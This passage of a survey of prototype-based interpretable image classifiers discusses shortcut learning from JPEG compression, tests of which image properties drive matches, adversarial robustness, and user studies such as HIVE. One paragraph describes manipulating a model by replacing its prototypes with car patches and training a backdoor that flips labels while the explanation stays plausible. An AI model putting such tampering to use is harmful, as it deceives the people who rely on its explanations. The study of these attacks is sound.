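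Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression to test whether the network also treats patches that look similar to a person as similar. JPEG is a common format that shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces. They chose 100 of CUB's 200 species at random and compressed all the photographs of those species to 20% quality. Similar differences in compression could arise by accident in a dataset that combined images from different sources.

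After training, they took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and recorded the strongest prototype's score. They then gave the network the uncompressed originals. In the published examples, which are again selected successes, the score fell sharply even though the two versions looked alike. The scores didn't all fall by the same proportion, and the strongest prototypes often differed between the two versions.

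The effect on accuracy covers the whole test set:

| Network | Same species compressed as in training | No photographs compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so all of the loss comes from the species whose photographs had been compressed. Since those species make up about half the test set, accuracy on them must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a sign of certain species.

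The label therefore usually changed along with the matches, unlike in the head-on-stomach examples. The lower scores were faithful because the network had lost evidence it relied on. The explanation for the compressed photograph was the misleading one. It paired similar-looking patches and gave them a high score without showing that compression had contributed, so a user would have attributed the score to the plumage.

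As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with 50% probability, so that compression was no longer a reliable clue. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was then between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most two points below that of ordinary ProtoPNets. The prototype scores became less erratic, but the problem did not disappear. This kind of remedy only works for traces that developers have thought of.

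### Which property made two patches match?

The noise and compression experiments reveal disagreements between the network and a person, but they don't show which visible properties the network uses. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues measure this in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* by altering one property of a photograph at a time and recording the change in the prototype's score at the same position. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or contrast, distort shapes with a wave-like warp, or smooth the image to remove texture.

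importance of a property = similarity before the change − similarity after it

Suppose a prototype of a cardinal's crest scores 2.40 in a photograph. Shifting the hue lowers the score to 0.90, while warping the shape lowers it to 2.20. These drops give hue an importance of 1.50 and shape 0.20, so the match depended mainly on the red colour.

A prototype's overall importance scores are averages of these values over the training photographs, with each photograph weighted by its original similarity score. Suppose a second photograph contains no crest, scores 0.30 and loses nothing when the hue shifts. A plain average would put the importance of hue at 0.75, but the weighted average is (2.40 × 1.50 + 0.30 × 0) / 2.70, or 1.33. The weighting prevents photographs without a crest from making hue look unimportant.

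The method corrected some natural misreadings of a trained ProtoPNet. One prototype showed red webbed feet. It depended mostly on hue and very little on shape, though a person might have expected it to match other webbed feet. Its best matches in other species confirmed that it responded to red feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye but depended little on hue. It also matched black-eyed birds, apparently because of the light and dark stripes around the eye.

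Nobody knows the true importance of each property, so Nauta, Jutte and colleagues could only check whether the results held for other matches. Their statistical check is unconvincing because they conclude that importance scores from training and test photographs don't differ significantly, but report tiny p-values, which normally indicate a difference.

They also tuned the five changes to move the network's features by the same average distance. If a network is especially sensitive to hue, this tuning gives it a smaller hue shift. The scores are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for deciding whether the whole network relies more on colour or on shape. The changes can also overlap, since smoothing away texture may blur an outline.

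*LucidPPN* argues that a user who is told "colour is important" still doesn't know which colour matters. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead shows several training patches for each prototype. If the patches have different shapes but the same shade of blue, the user can infer that the shade matters. If they are all red crests, the user can't tell whether colour or shape matters, because the patches share both.

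LucidPPN's separate colour and greyscale branches avoid this ambiguity, because the model scores each one and multiplies the results. A head with a greyscale score of 0.9 and a colour score of 0.2 would get 0.18, and the user could see that the colour was wrong. Its developers tested the reliance on colour by randomly rotating the hues in CUB photographs while preserving their brightness:

| Model | Accuracy, original colours | Accuracy, altered colours |
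|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net depends heavily on colour, but its users could not have learned this from the patches alone. In one study, 60 online participants used explanations without scores to guess which of two species the model had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% by chance. Separating colour may not account for the whole difference, because LucidPPN's explanations also mark the body parts on a drawing of a bird.

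### Replacing the prototypes with pictures of cars

The experiments so far change the query image, but Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes. They trained the transformer-based ProtoViT to recognise CUB's birds, then replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. The altered models still classified 77.8% to 85.7% of the test birds correctly, depending on the network, compared with 84.5% to 87.2% for the originals. In one explanation, the model identified a bird largely by the resemblance between its eye and a headlight.

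Such an explanation is faithful because the model does compare the bird with vectors taken from cars, but it is useless to a birdwatcher, and a model's accuracy is little help in detecting this problem. The result also makes sensible pictures weaker evidence of sensible reasoning, because a model can be almost as accurate with pictures unrelated to birds. This is probably because the final layer can learn to use many different sets of reference vectors, whatever their pictures show.

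People may not notice the problem, because they tend to find the resemblance they are looking for. They could explain even some of the car matches, such as a black wing paired with a black car door. Baniecki and Biecek warn that users make the same kind of guess about ordinary prototypes, though they did not test this with participants. Most users would surely question a headlight, but few would recognise that a bird came from a species outside CUB. When the replacement pictures showed such birds, accuracy was between 79.7% and 85.6%.

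This manipulation requires full access to the model, so it matters most to people who rely on a model someone else supplied. PIP-Net has no projection step, so the manipulation doesn't work on it. But Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls PIP-Net's training can train it so that a hidden mark in an image changes the predicted label while the explanation still looks ordinary. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the model.

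Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" and can create a false sense of security. Their experiments support the second claim better than the first, because they show that an accurate model can have meaningless prototypes, but not that ordinary training usually produces them.

### Must an explanation withstand adversarial noise?

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) argue in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a model isn't interpretable if changes too small to see can alter its prediction, because it can't be relying on features that people recognise. They think a prediction should change only when the image has changed enough to alter a person's judgement. This standard is hard to meet. Adversarial noise, which is designed to change a model's behaviour, reduced the accuracy of Hoffmann and colleagues' standard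 ProtoPNets to zero, and Khan and colleagues concede that their own more robust models still fall short of the standard on colour photographs.

Other papers apply a similar demand to the explanation itself. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that users may expect each prediction to have a single explanation, so if the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same, they have reason to doubt all the explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that requiring robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones.

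Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to continuity tests applies here too, since an unstable explanation may accurately describe an unstable model. For this reason, *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) notes that resistance to attack is not an accepted measure of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) accepts the same point and describes first making the model robust as the natural strategy.

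When noise makes ProtoPNet's head prototype match the stomach instead, an explanation that still pointed to the head would be more stable but wrong. The fault is in the model's features, so a better way of drawing the match could not fix it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that affected the output, including noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject needs the stable features and may reasonably want the explanation to be more robust than the model. For the networks trained on compressed photographs, the developer would want to know about the compression, while a birdwatcher would want to know which markings distinguish the species.

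A user who has learned that a prototype means "head" needs that meaning to hold for the images they will actually see, so faithfulness alone isn't enough. When nobody has a motive to attack the model, accidental differences between cameras or file formats are a more important test than noise designed to fool it.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as "a call for caution" and do not dispute that prototype explanations are generally useful. They find the effect of adversarial noise unsurprising and consider compression more relevant to practitioners, whose images may differ in lighting, device or zoom. They worry most about fields such as medical imaging, where people are less likely to notice an absurd match than in photos of birds.

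### The accuracy cost of robust training

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it made matches harder to move but greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs:

| Network | Photographs with a moved match | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% → 34.0% | 75.8% → 56.3% |
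| ResNet-34 | 93.0% → 27.0% | 79.6% → 58.8% |

Khan and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the features move more than L times as far as the pixels did. If no movement shorter than ε in the feature space can change the label, and the network never increases distances by more than a factor of L, then no change to the image smaller than ε/L can change the label. For example, with ε at 0.5 and L at 5, any change to the image smaller than 0.1 would leave the label the same.

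The penalty encourages this limit but doesn't guarantee it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded it. In the prototype models, where each prototype stands for a whole image, accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.1% on handwritten digits but fell from 79.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 67.2% on larger photographs. Resistance to attacks also improved most clearly on digits, where the model kept about 53% accuracy under an attack that reduced the ordinary models' accuracy almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, one of the three attacks needed no more distortion to change the label than before the extra training.

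Robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate form of adversarial training to an audio version of ProtoPNet and to an ordinary network. Average performance on unaltered recordings improved by up to a relative 10.5%. The test recordings came from noisy natural soundscapes and differed greatly from the training recordings, so learning to ignore small disturbances may have helped the models handle both the attacks and the new setting.

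Under one attack, the audio model's prototype stability score rose from 0.27 to 0.65. The score combines how much classification performance survives the attack, which rose from 0.18 to 0.52, and how well the features resist being pulled towards a chosen prototype, which rose from 0.74 to 0.94. Much of the improvement therefore came from more reliable labels rather than steadier matches. Heinrich and colleagues note that earlier prototype models lost accuracy when trained with a simpler, one-step attack, the kind Hoffmann and colleagues used. Some of ProtoPNet's loss of about 20 points may therefore be due to the training method, but we can't tell from sound recordings how much a better method would recover on photographs.

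## Can people use prototype explanations to spot wrong predictions?

People who rely on a classifier often can't check its labels themselves, but a prototype explanation could help them tell when a label is wrong. If the cardinal-and-jay model labelled a red tanager a cardinal, the user might notice that the tanager lacks the crest shown in the prototype and reject the label. People may miss such mismatches even when the prototypes are faithful and consistent, so researchers have to test with users whether they notice them.

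### The HIVE experiments

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 50 in each of 19 studies. Each study tested one explanation method on one task. For comparison, they included two methods that explain predictions with heat maps. Grad-CAM works out which regions of the image contributed to a prediction after the model has made it. BagNet predicts by scoring small regions separately and adding up the scores, so its heat map shows the evidence it used.

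In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the right class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used CUB's bird species, which most people can't tell apart, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

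They also simplified the explanations after pilot studies. Participants in the ProtoPNet study saw the pairs of matching patches without the similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which presents a rival crowd study, criticises this omission. The ProtoTree in the experiments had 511 decision nodes and took up to ten steps to reach a label, but participants in its distinction task made only the last two decisions, which led to one of four species.

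### Believing wrong predictions

The table gives the results of the agreement task on birds. The difference between how often people accept right and wrong predictions would be zero if they learned nothing from an explanation, and 100 percentage points if they could always tell the two apart.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
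| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just been told. ProtoPNet has the largest difference, but its lead over BagNet is too small to mean much. Results varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 36 points on ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

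ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped participants spot wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues could not distinguish participants' overall accuracy from guessing. In another version of the study, participants pointed out the first step they disagreed with, and their accuracy was 52.8%, against 50% by chance. They probably had more trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph than understanding decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly.

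Later papers repeated the agreement task with newer methods, using 60 participants for each dataset. In *InfoDisent* (2024), participants accepted 80.7% of the right bird predictions and 57.3% of the wrong ones, a difference of 23.4 points. In *EPIC*, which draws its prototypes from an already trained network, participants accepted wrong bird predictions more often (70.6%) than right ones (61.1%). On the everyday objects in ImageNet, participants accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones, by 15.5 points for *InfoDisent* and 8.4 for *EPIC*. The studies used different models and participants, so small gaps between them are unreliable, but participants still accepted more than half of the wrong bird predictions with both methods.

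### Choosing among four explanations

Participants did better in the distinction task when the model's prediction was right. Guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Right class chosen, model right | Right class chosen, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | Not tested |

Participants given ProtoTree explanations had to make two correct decisions to reach the right species. If the decisions were independent and equally hard, their overall accuracy of 33.8% would correspond to about 58% on each decision, compared with 50% by chance.

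The two missing results matter because the heat maps became much less useful when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class they thought the model had chosen. When Grad-CAM was used to explain wrong predictions, participants identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct species. The explanations apparently led many participants to the model's wrong answer.

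ProtoPNet's 54.5% could have come about in the same way. Someone who always picks the most convincing set of matches will often be right when the model is right and wrong when it is wrong. Without a test on wrong predictions, we can't tell whether ProtoPNet's explanations help people find the right species after an error, or whether they fail as badly as Grad-CAM's. HIVE's only evidence about errors for the prototype models comes from the agreement task.

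The two-option task in *LucidPPN* measures simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's output, so it doesn't fill this gap. Participants choose which of the model's two leading classes it predicted. *InfoDisent* cites earlier results of 51.5% for ProtoPNet, no better than guessing, and 62.1% for ProtoConcepts, Ma and colleagues' model, which shows several patches per prototype. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations may have done better in HIVE because they could rule out weaker candidates, whereas the two leading classes often have similar matches. The study in *LucidPPN* used only photographs that both of its models had classified correctly, so participants had no errors to spot.

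### Similarity ratings and preferences

One possible reason for these results is that the models' similarity scores don't match people's judgments of which patches look alike. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of each pair of patches and compared the ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A high ProtoTree score is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a person will find the patches similar.

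The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores aren't comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values correspond to a test on only ten data points, presumably one for each of the ten prototypes ranked by strength. If rank 1 is the strongest match, a negative correlation means that people and the model tend to agree. A correlation of −0.52 would then be moderate agreement, but ten points provide only weak evidence either way.

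Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. Averaged across all the explanation methods, they wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy in the original experiments by Chen and colleagues, which would be acceptable by that standard.

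This preference is poor evidence that explanations help, because many of the same participants had just accepted wrong predictions. They also tended to overestimate how well they understood the method. Their average rating of their own understanding, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.8 after the task to 3.5 once they saw how well they had done.

### Comparing explanations with no explanation

HIVE shows that people believe many wrong predictions when they see explanations, but it does not show that the explanations are the cause. People might believe the predictions simply because they trust computers. HIVE compares its results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge.

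*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a bird study with 355 participants, about 60 for each type of explanation, who each judged 30 predictions. For each prediction, participants first saw six photographs of the predicted species, then the query image, the predicted name and the model's confidence. A control group saw nothing more, while others also saw training photographs that had led to the prediction.

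One of the classifiers, CHM-Corr, resembles a part-prototype network but has no learned prototypes. It finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the query image and reorders them by their five best-matching patches. It then predicts the most common species among the top 20. Its users saw up to five of these photographs, with the matching patches marked. The table compares them with users of a nearest-neighbour classifier, who saw similar photographs without marked patches.

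| What people saw | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 points |
| Matched patches | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 points |

The 96.3% follows from that group's overall accuracy, because half of the sampled predictions were wrong.

People accepted most wrong predictions even without an explanation, so explanations can't be the only cause of the overconfidence that HIVE found. Showing nearest neighbours made people more overconfident, and showing matched patches made them less so. The patch markings seem to have caused the improvement. When Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen showed CHM-Corr's photographs without the markings, people's overall accuracy was 65.7%, almost the same as the 65.5% without an explanation. With the markings, it was 69.7%. This is encouraging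 for part-prototype networks, which also display pairs of patches. However, each group judged a separate sample of predictions, and some samples may have been harder than others.

On ImageNet, the group without explanations was the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for the groups that saw explanations. Most people already know what everyday objects such as toasters look like, so seeing more examples may help them little and may mislead them.

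A smaller experiment tested a model based on ProtoPNet in this way. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. They counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than the clinician's own, and didn't move towards it when it wasn't. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not a significant change. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

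### Which examples expose an error?

Nearest neighbours may mislead people because the software selects them for their resemblance to the query image. Even when the predicted species is wrong, the software can usually find a few birds of that species that look much like the one in the query image. The user sees these good matches but not the other species that would match even better.

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of examples in an experiment with 60 people. 33 people saw five examples of the predicted species, and 27 saw one example from each of the model's five most likely species. Seeing examples from different species raised the share of wrong predictions that people rejected from 22.3% to 49.3%, but lowered the share of right predictions they accepted from 91.0% to 79.8%. People's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%.

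That gain depends on how many of the predictions are wrong. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues sampled equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but their classifier was right on 88.6% of CUB's test photographs. If people behaved the same way with that proportion of right predictions, those who saw only the predicted species would judge about 83% of predictions correctly, and those who saw the mixed set about 76%. Someone who accepted every label would be right 88.6% of the time. Among 1,000 predictions, people who saw the mixed set would catch about 31 more errors than those who saw only the predicted species, but would also reject about 99 more correct labels. This could be worthwhile if missing an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct label.

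When most predictions are right, explanations can improve people's overall accuracy even if people catch fewer errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested more detailed AI advice, including written explanations, in an experiment where 75% of the advice was correct. People followed 77.4% of the correct advice in its most detailed form, compared with 67.8% in its simple form. But they also overrode less of the incorrect advice, 35.4% instead of 43.8%. Their overall accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mainly because they agreed more often with advice that was usually right. They were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment didn't use examples as explanations, but it shows why overall accuracy can't establish that an explanation helps people spot errors.

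Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also estimated how accurate the final labels would be if a classifier decided the cases it was most confident about and people decided the rest. On birds, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with the nearest-neighbour classifier alone. It raised accuracy by only 0.8 points for CHM-Corr, whose explanations were more useful.

Examples from the predicted class can still expose an error if they are typical of that class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants. The method made a typical image of each class from the median value of every pixel, then picked the three training examples closest to that image in the regions that mattered most to the classifier. A comparison group saw three ordinary nearest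 neighbours.

The 98 participants judged 18 right and 18 wrong predictions on a five-point scale, where a higher rating meant the label seemed more correct. Typical examples lowered the average rating of wrong predictions from 2.83 to 2.49. Unlike the mixed set of birds, they did not noticeably reduce confidence in right predictions, which were rated 4.33 instead of 4.35. The share of correct judgements rose modestly, from 65% to 70%, and participants answered about three seconds faster. Participants didn't find the typical examples more helpful or trust the system more, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown the benefit. Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so their experiment only compares two ways of choosing them.

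ProtoPNet's explanations share features with both kinds of example. Each prototype belongs to a class and stays the same for every photograph, so it could be typical of that class. But the model shows each prototype next to the part of the photograph that matches it best, which could hide a mismatch elsewhere. Showing the matches for several likely species might counter this, as it did for whole photographs. Running HIVE's distinction task on ProtoPNet's wrong predictions could test whether it does.

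### Anticipating a driving agent's failures

Vamshi and Yang (2026) report a more favourable result in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that learned to drive a simulated racing car by trial and error. Their system adds a prototype layer to the trained agent and stores one whole scene for each type of action, such as braking or turning left. It chooses an action by comparing the current scene with the stored ones, using ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity formula.

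Two groups of 25 people saw 20 scenes and rated how likely the car was to drive safely in each. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenes and failed in the other ten, which contained new types of road and red obstacles. One group saw the prototypes, and the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

Both groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. For the altered scenes, people who saw prototypes gave ratings closer to the true outcome, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang plot these results but report no effect sizes or significance tests for them, so the size and reliability of the benefit are uncertain.

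The result is compatible with HIVE because the two studies involved different kinds of errors. A red obstacle on a racetrack is obvious, and most people understand why it is dangerous. A misclassified bird may differ from the predicted species only in the colour of its throat, and a novice doesn't know whether that matters. Participants in the driving study also had to predict what the agent would do, whereas those in HIVE judged a label the model had already given.

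The studies also used different kinds of prototypes. The driving study showed complete scenes that stayed the same throughout, so participants could see that an altered scene looked unlike any of them. HIVE showed small patches next to their best matches in the photograph, which drew attention to similarities. Whole-scene prototypes may therefore be better at revealing unfamiliar situations, even if they show less about which details the model used.

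Unlike HIVE, the driving study included a group without explanations, but that group received only text. Any pictures of ordinary driving might have helped people recognise the altered scenes as unusual, even if the agent did not use them in its decisions. The statement about millions of simulations could also have made the car sound safer. A third group that saw randomly chosen training scenes would show whether the prototypes themselves were responsible for the difference.

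An earlier version of the system, in which people chose the prototypes, provides some further support. In the user study reported in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023), the prototypes led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than an unexplained agent or standard explanation methods. Vamshi and Yang asked participants how well each prototype represented its action. The automatically chosen prototypes scored about as well as the human-chosen ones for acceleration and slightly worse for the other actions.

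## Do people recognise prototypes and accept the matches?

To judge a label in HIVE, participants had to recognise each prototype, decide whether it resembled the marked part of the photograph, and weigh all the matches together. The results don't show which step failed when participants accepted a wrong label. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, by Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, reports a separate crowd experiment for each step.

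### The objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales whose options may mean different things to different people. The scales are fairly coarse. The *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* lists four points on the similarity scale: "not similar", "somewhat not similar", "somewhat similar" and "similar". People could still draw the line between the middle two in different places, which would weaken the correlations between their ratings and the models' scores. But this hardly affects HIVE's main results, because people pick one of four classes in the distinction task, and the share of accepted predictions in the agreement task depends only on which half of the scale they use.

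Another objection is that HIVE hides the similarity scores and groups the prototypes by class, unlike many of the models. Kim and colleagues removed the scores and shuffled the prototypes so that the model's ratings would not influence people's own, which makes sense when the aim is to compare the two. But participants then couldn't give a match with a score of 6 twice the weight of one with a score of 3, as ProtoPNet does, so HIVE tested a reduced version of the scoring sheet. Grouping by class is easier to defend, because a ProtoPNet class gets nearly all of its score from its own prototypes.

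The objection to HIVE's boxes is well founded, because a rectangle around two patches of background can include the bird between them and suggest a sensible match that never happened. Davoodi and colleagues instead outline the area where the map's values exceed 70%. The outline follows the map more closely than a box does, but the map can highlight the wrong place. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that ProtoTree's enlarged map highlighted, the model's match scores barely changed. Davoodi and colleagues used the published code for most of the models, so their outlines probably have the same fault.

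They also point out that HIVE covered only two part-prototype networks and one dataset, and that its participants probably couldn't tell 200 bird species apart. The lack of expertise was intentional, but it makes the errors harder to interpret, because a person could judge every match well and still not know which differences matter.

### Three experiments on seven methods

Davoodi and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and SPARROW, a version of ProtoPNet with extra training terms meant to make its prototypes distinct and coherent. As a baseline they added ACE, which cuts photographs into segments and groups those that an ordinary network represents similarly, with each group counting as a concept. Unlike the other methods, ACE is not a classifier.

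The photographs showed birds from CUB, cars from a dataset of 196 models, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives from ImageNet. All the part-prototype networks used a ResNet-18. They reached at least 70% accuracy on birds and cars and 90% on the ImageNet animals, except ProtoPool, which reached 49.5% on cars.

The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In the first experiment they judged only the prototypes, and in the second they judged whether a prototype and its match in a photograph showed similar things. Both experiments had a version in which people had to choose the better of two items from different methods, and another in which they could also answer "both" or "none", which shows how often they found a method's items acceptable at all. In the third experiment, people predicted the model's output from an explanation.

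The table gives the results for the versions with "both" and "none", and for the prediction experiment, which did not include ProtoTree or ACE.

| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match similar | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
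| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

### Recognising a prototype

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but only about half of SPARROW's. In forced choices, they preferred TesNet's prototypes in 73.26% of comparisons and ProtoTree's in 63.64%, but preferred those of SPARROW, Deformable ProtoPNet and ACE in fewer than 40% each.

Davoodi and colleagues suggested reasons for these differences but did not test them. SPARROW's training favours patches that occur frequently, which are often background. Deformable ProtoPNet's patches may be too small to show much, and ProtoPool's may be too broad. ProtoTree makes only a few decisions per image, so it may have to pick distinctive features.

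The instructions set a fairly low standard. A good patch had to contain only relevant and identifying parts of the subject. Participants were asked to imagine someone pointing to it and saying that the image showed a bird, a car or a lion because of this part. A clear picture of any bird's head would meet that standard, even though ProtoPNet has to tell 200 kinds of bird apart. TesNet's 95.18% therefore means that its prototypes nearly always show a recognisable part of the subject. People may still not have known which species a prototype stood for, or whether the model had used the eye, the colour or the outline.

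Participant selection may also have influenced the figures. Davoodi and colleagues admitted only people who scored perfectly on a seven-pair qualification test, and they placed two pairs with known answers in every batch of ten. This keeps out careless workers, but also anyone who honestly disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good patch.

The version with "both" and "none" isn't an entirely absolute measure either, because people still saw two prototypes side by side. They accepted 74.07% of ACE's concepts when the other picture came from Deformable ProtoPNet, but only 42.55% when it came from ProtoPool. Some of that gap is probably chance, because the 1,304 pairs average about 62 per combination of methods. The totals for each method are more reliable.

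Rymarczyk and colleagues had concluded from their own user study that ProtoPool's special similarity function makes the model substantially more interpretable. Their participants rated prototypes from ProtoPool, ProtoTree and a version of ProtoPool without that function, in random order and without knowing which model each came from. When Davoodi and colleagues made participants choose between models, however, they chose ProtoTree's prototypes over ProtoPool's 63.54% of the time. ProtoPool trained poorly on cars, which could have contributed to this result because the published percentages combine all three datasets.

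People may recognise a set of prototypes more easily than a single one. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) tested this with a game of "Guess who?" in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. They showed 15 people the prototypes of a class and asked them to pick it from ten options, such as ambulance, mosque, snowmobile and toaster. The options were everyday objects from ImageNet, so the task required no expert knowledge. Nauta and Seifert cite the study's scores of 98% for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, compared with 10% for random guessing.

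In the second part, participants saw each prototype with the name of its class and said whether it was useful for identifying that class. All 15 found the prototype useful in only 27% of cases for ProtoPNet and 20% for ProtoTree. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude that many prototypes contribute little to human understanding.

However, requiring all 15 people to agree is a strict standard. If each person independently had a 92% chance of saying yes to every prototype, all 15 would agree on only about 29% of them (0.92¹⁵ ≈ 0.29). The 27% is therefore compatible with prototypes that most people found useful, and the average approval rate would have been more informative.

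The 98% has the opposite weakness, because a person needs only one revealing picture among ten to guess the class. If each prototype had only a 30% chance of giving the class away, the chance that at least one of ten did so would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. For example, a person could guess "snowmobile" from the ProtoPNet prototypes that showed the whole vehicle, but would learn nothing from those that showed only background.

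Prototypes can be poor even when the subjects are familiar and the images uncluttered. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes, in which each of three classes had its own combination of three shapes. Accuracy was high, but all the prototypes of one class focused on the background, and others mixed parts of a cube with parts of a cone, where a person would expect one prototype per shape. With even simpler scenes, in which each class had two shapes that no other class shared, both prototypes of a class showed the same thing. One shape was enough to identify the class, so training did not favour learning the second.

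### Accepting a match

In the second experiment, Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that contributed most to each classification. Participants judged whether the region marked in the prototype's image was conceptually close to the region marked in the query image. The instructions gave a cat's face and a cat's paws as an example of regions that are not close.

People found the matches similar in only 42.98% of cases for TesNet, the best method, and 40.41% for ProtoPNet. They therefore rejected more than half of the matches that most influenced the models' predictions, and would probably reject a larger share of the weaker matches further down a scoring sheet.

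The networks apparently mislabelled a few of the photographs, which would explain some of the rejections but not most of them. If the networks labelled at least 70% of the photographs correctly, and people rejected every match that supported a wrong label, they still rejected more than a third of TesNet's matches that supported correct ones.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than the low level of acceptance. When people had to choose the better of two matches, TesNet won 71.88% of its comparisons and ProtoPNet 64.47%, but the two were almost level when compared with each other, with ProtoPNet slightly ahead. The order of the four methods below them changed when people could also answer "both" or "none", and in that version only five percentage points separated the four. Davoodi and colleagues report no significance tests.

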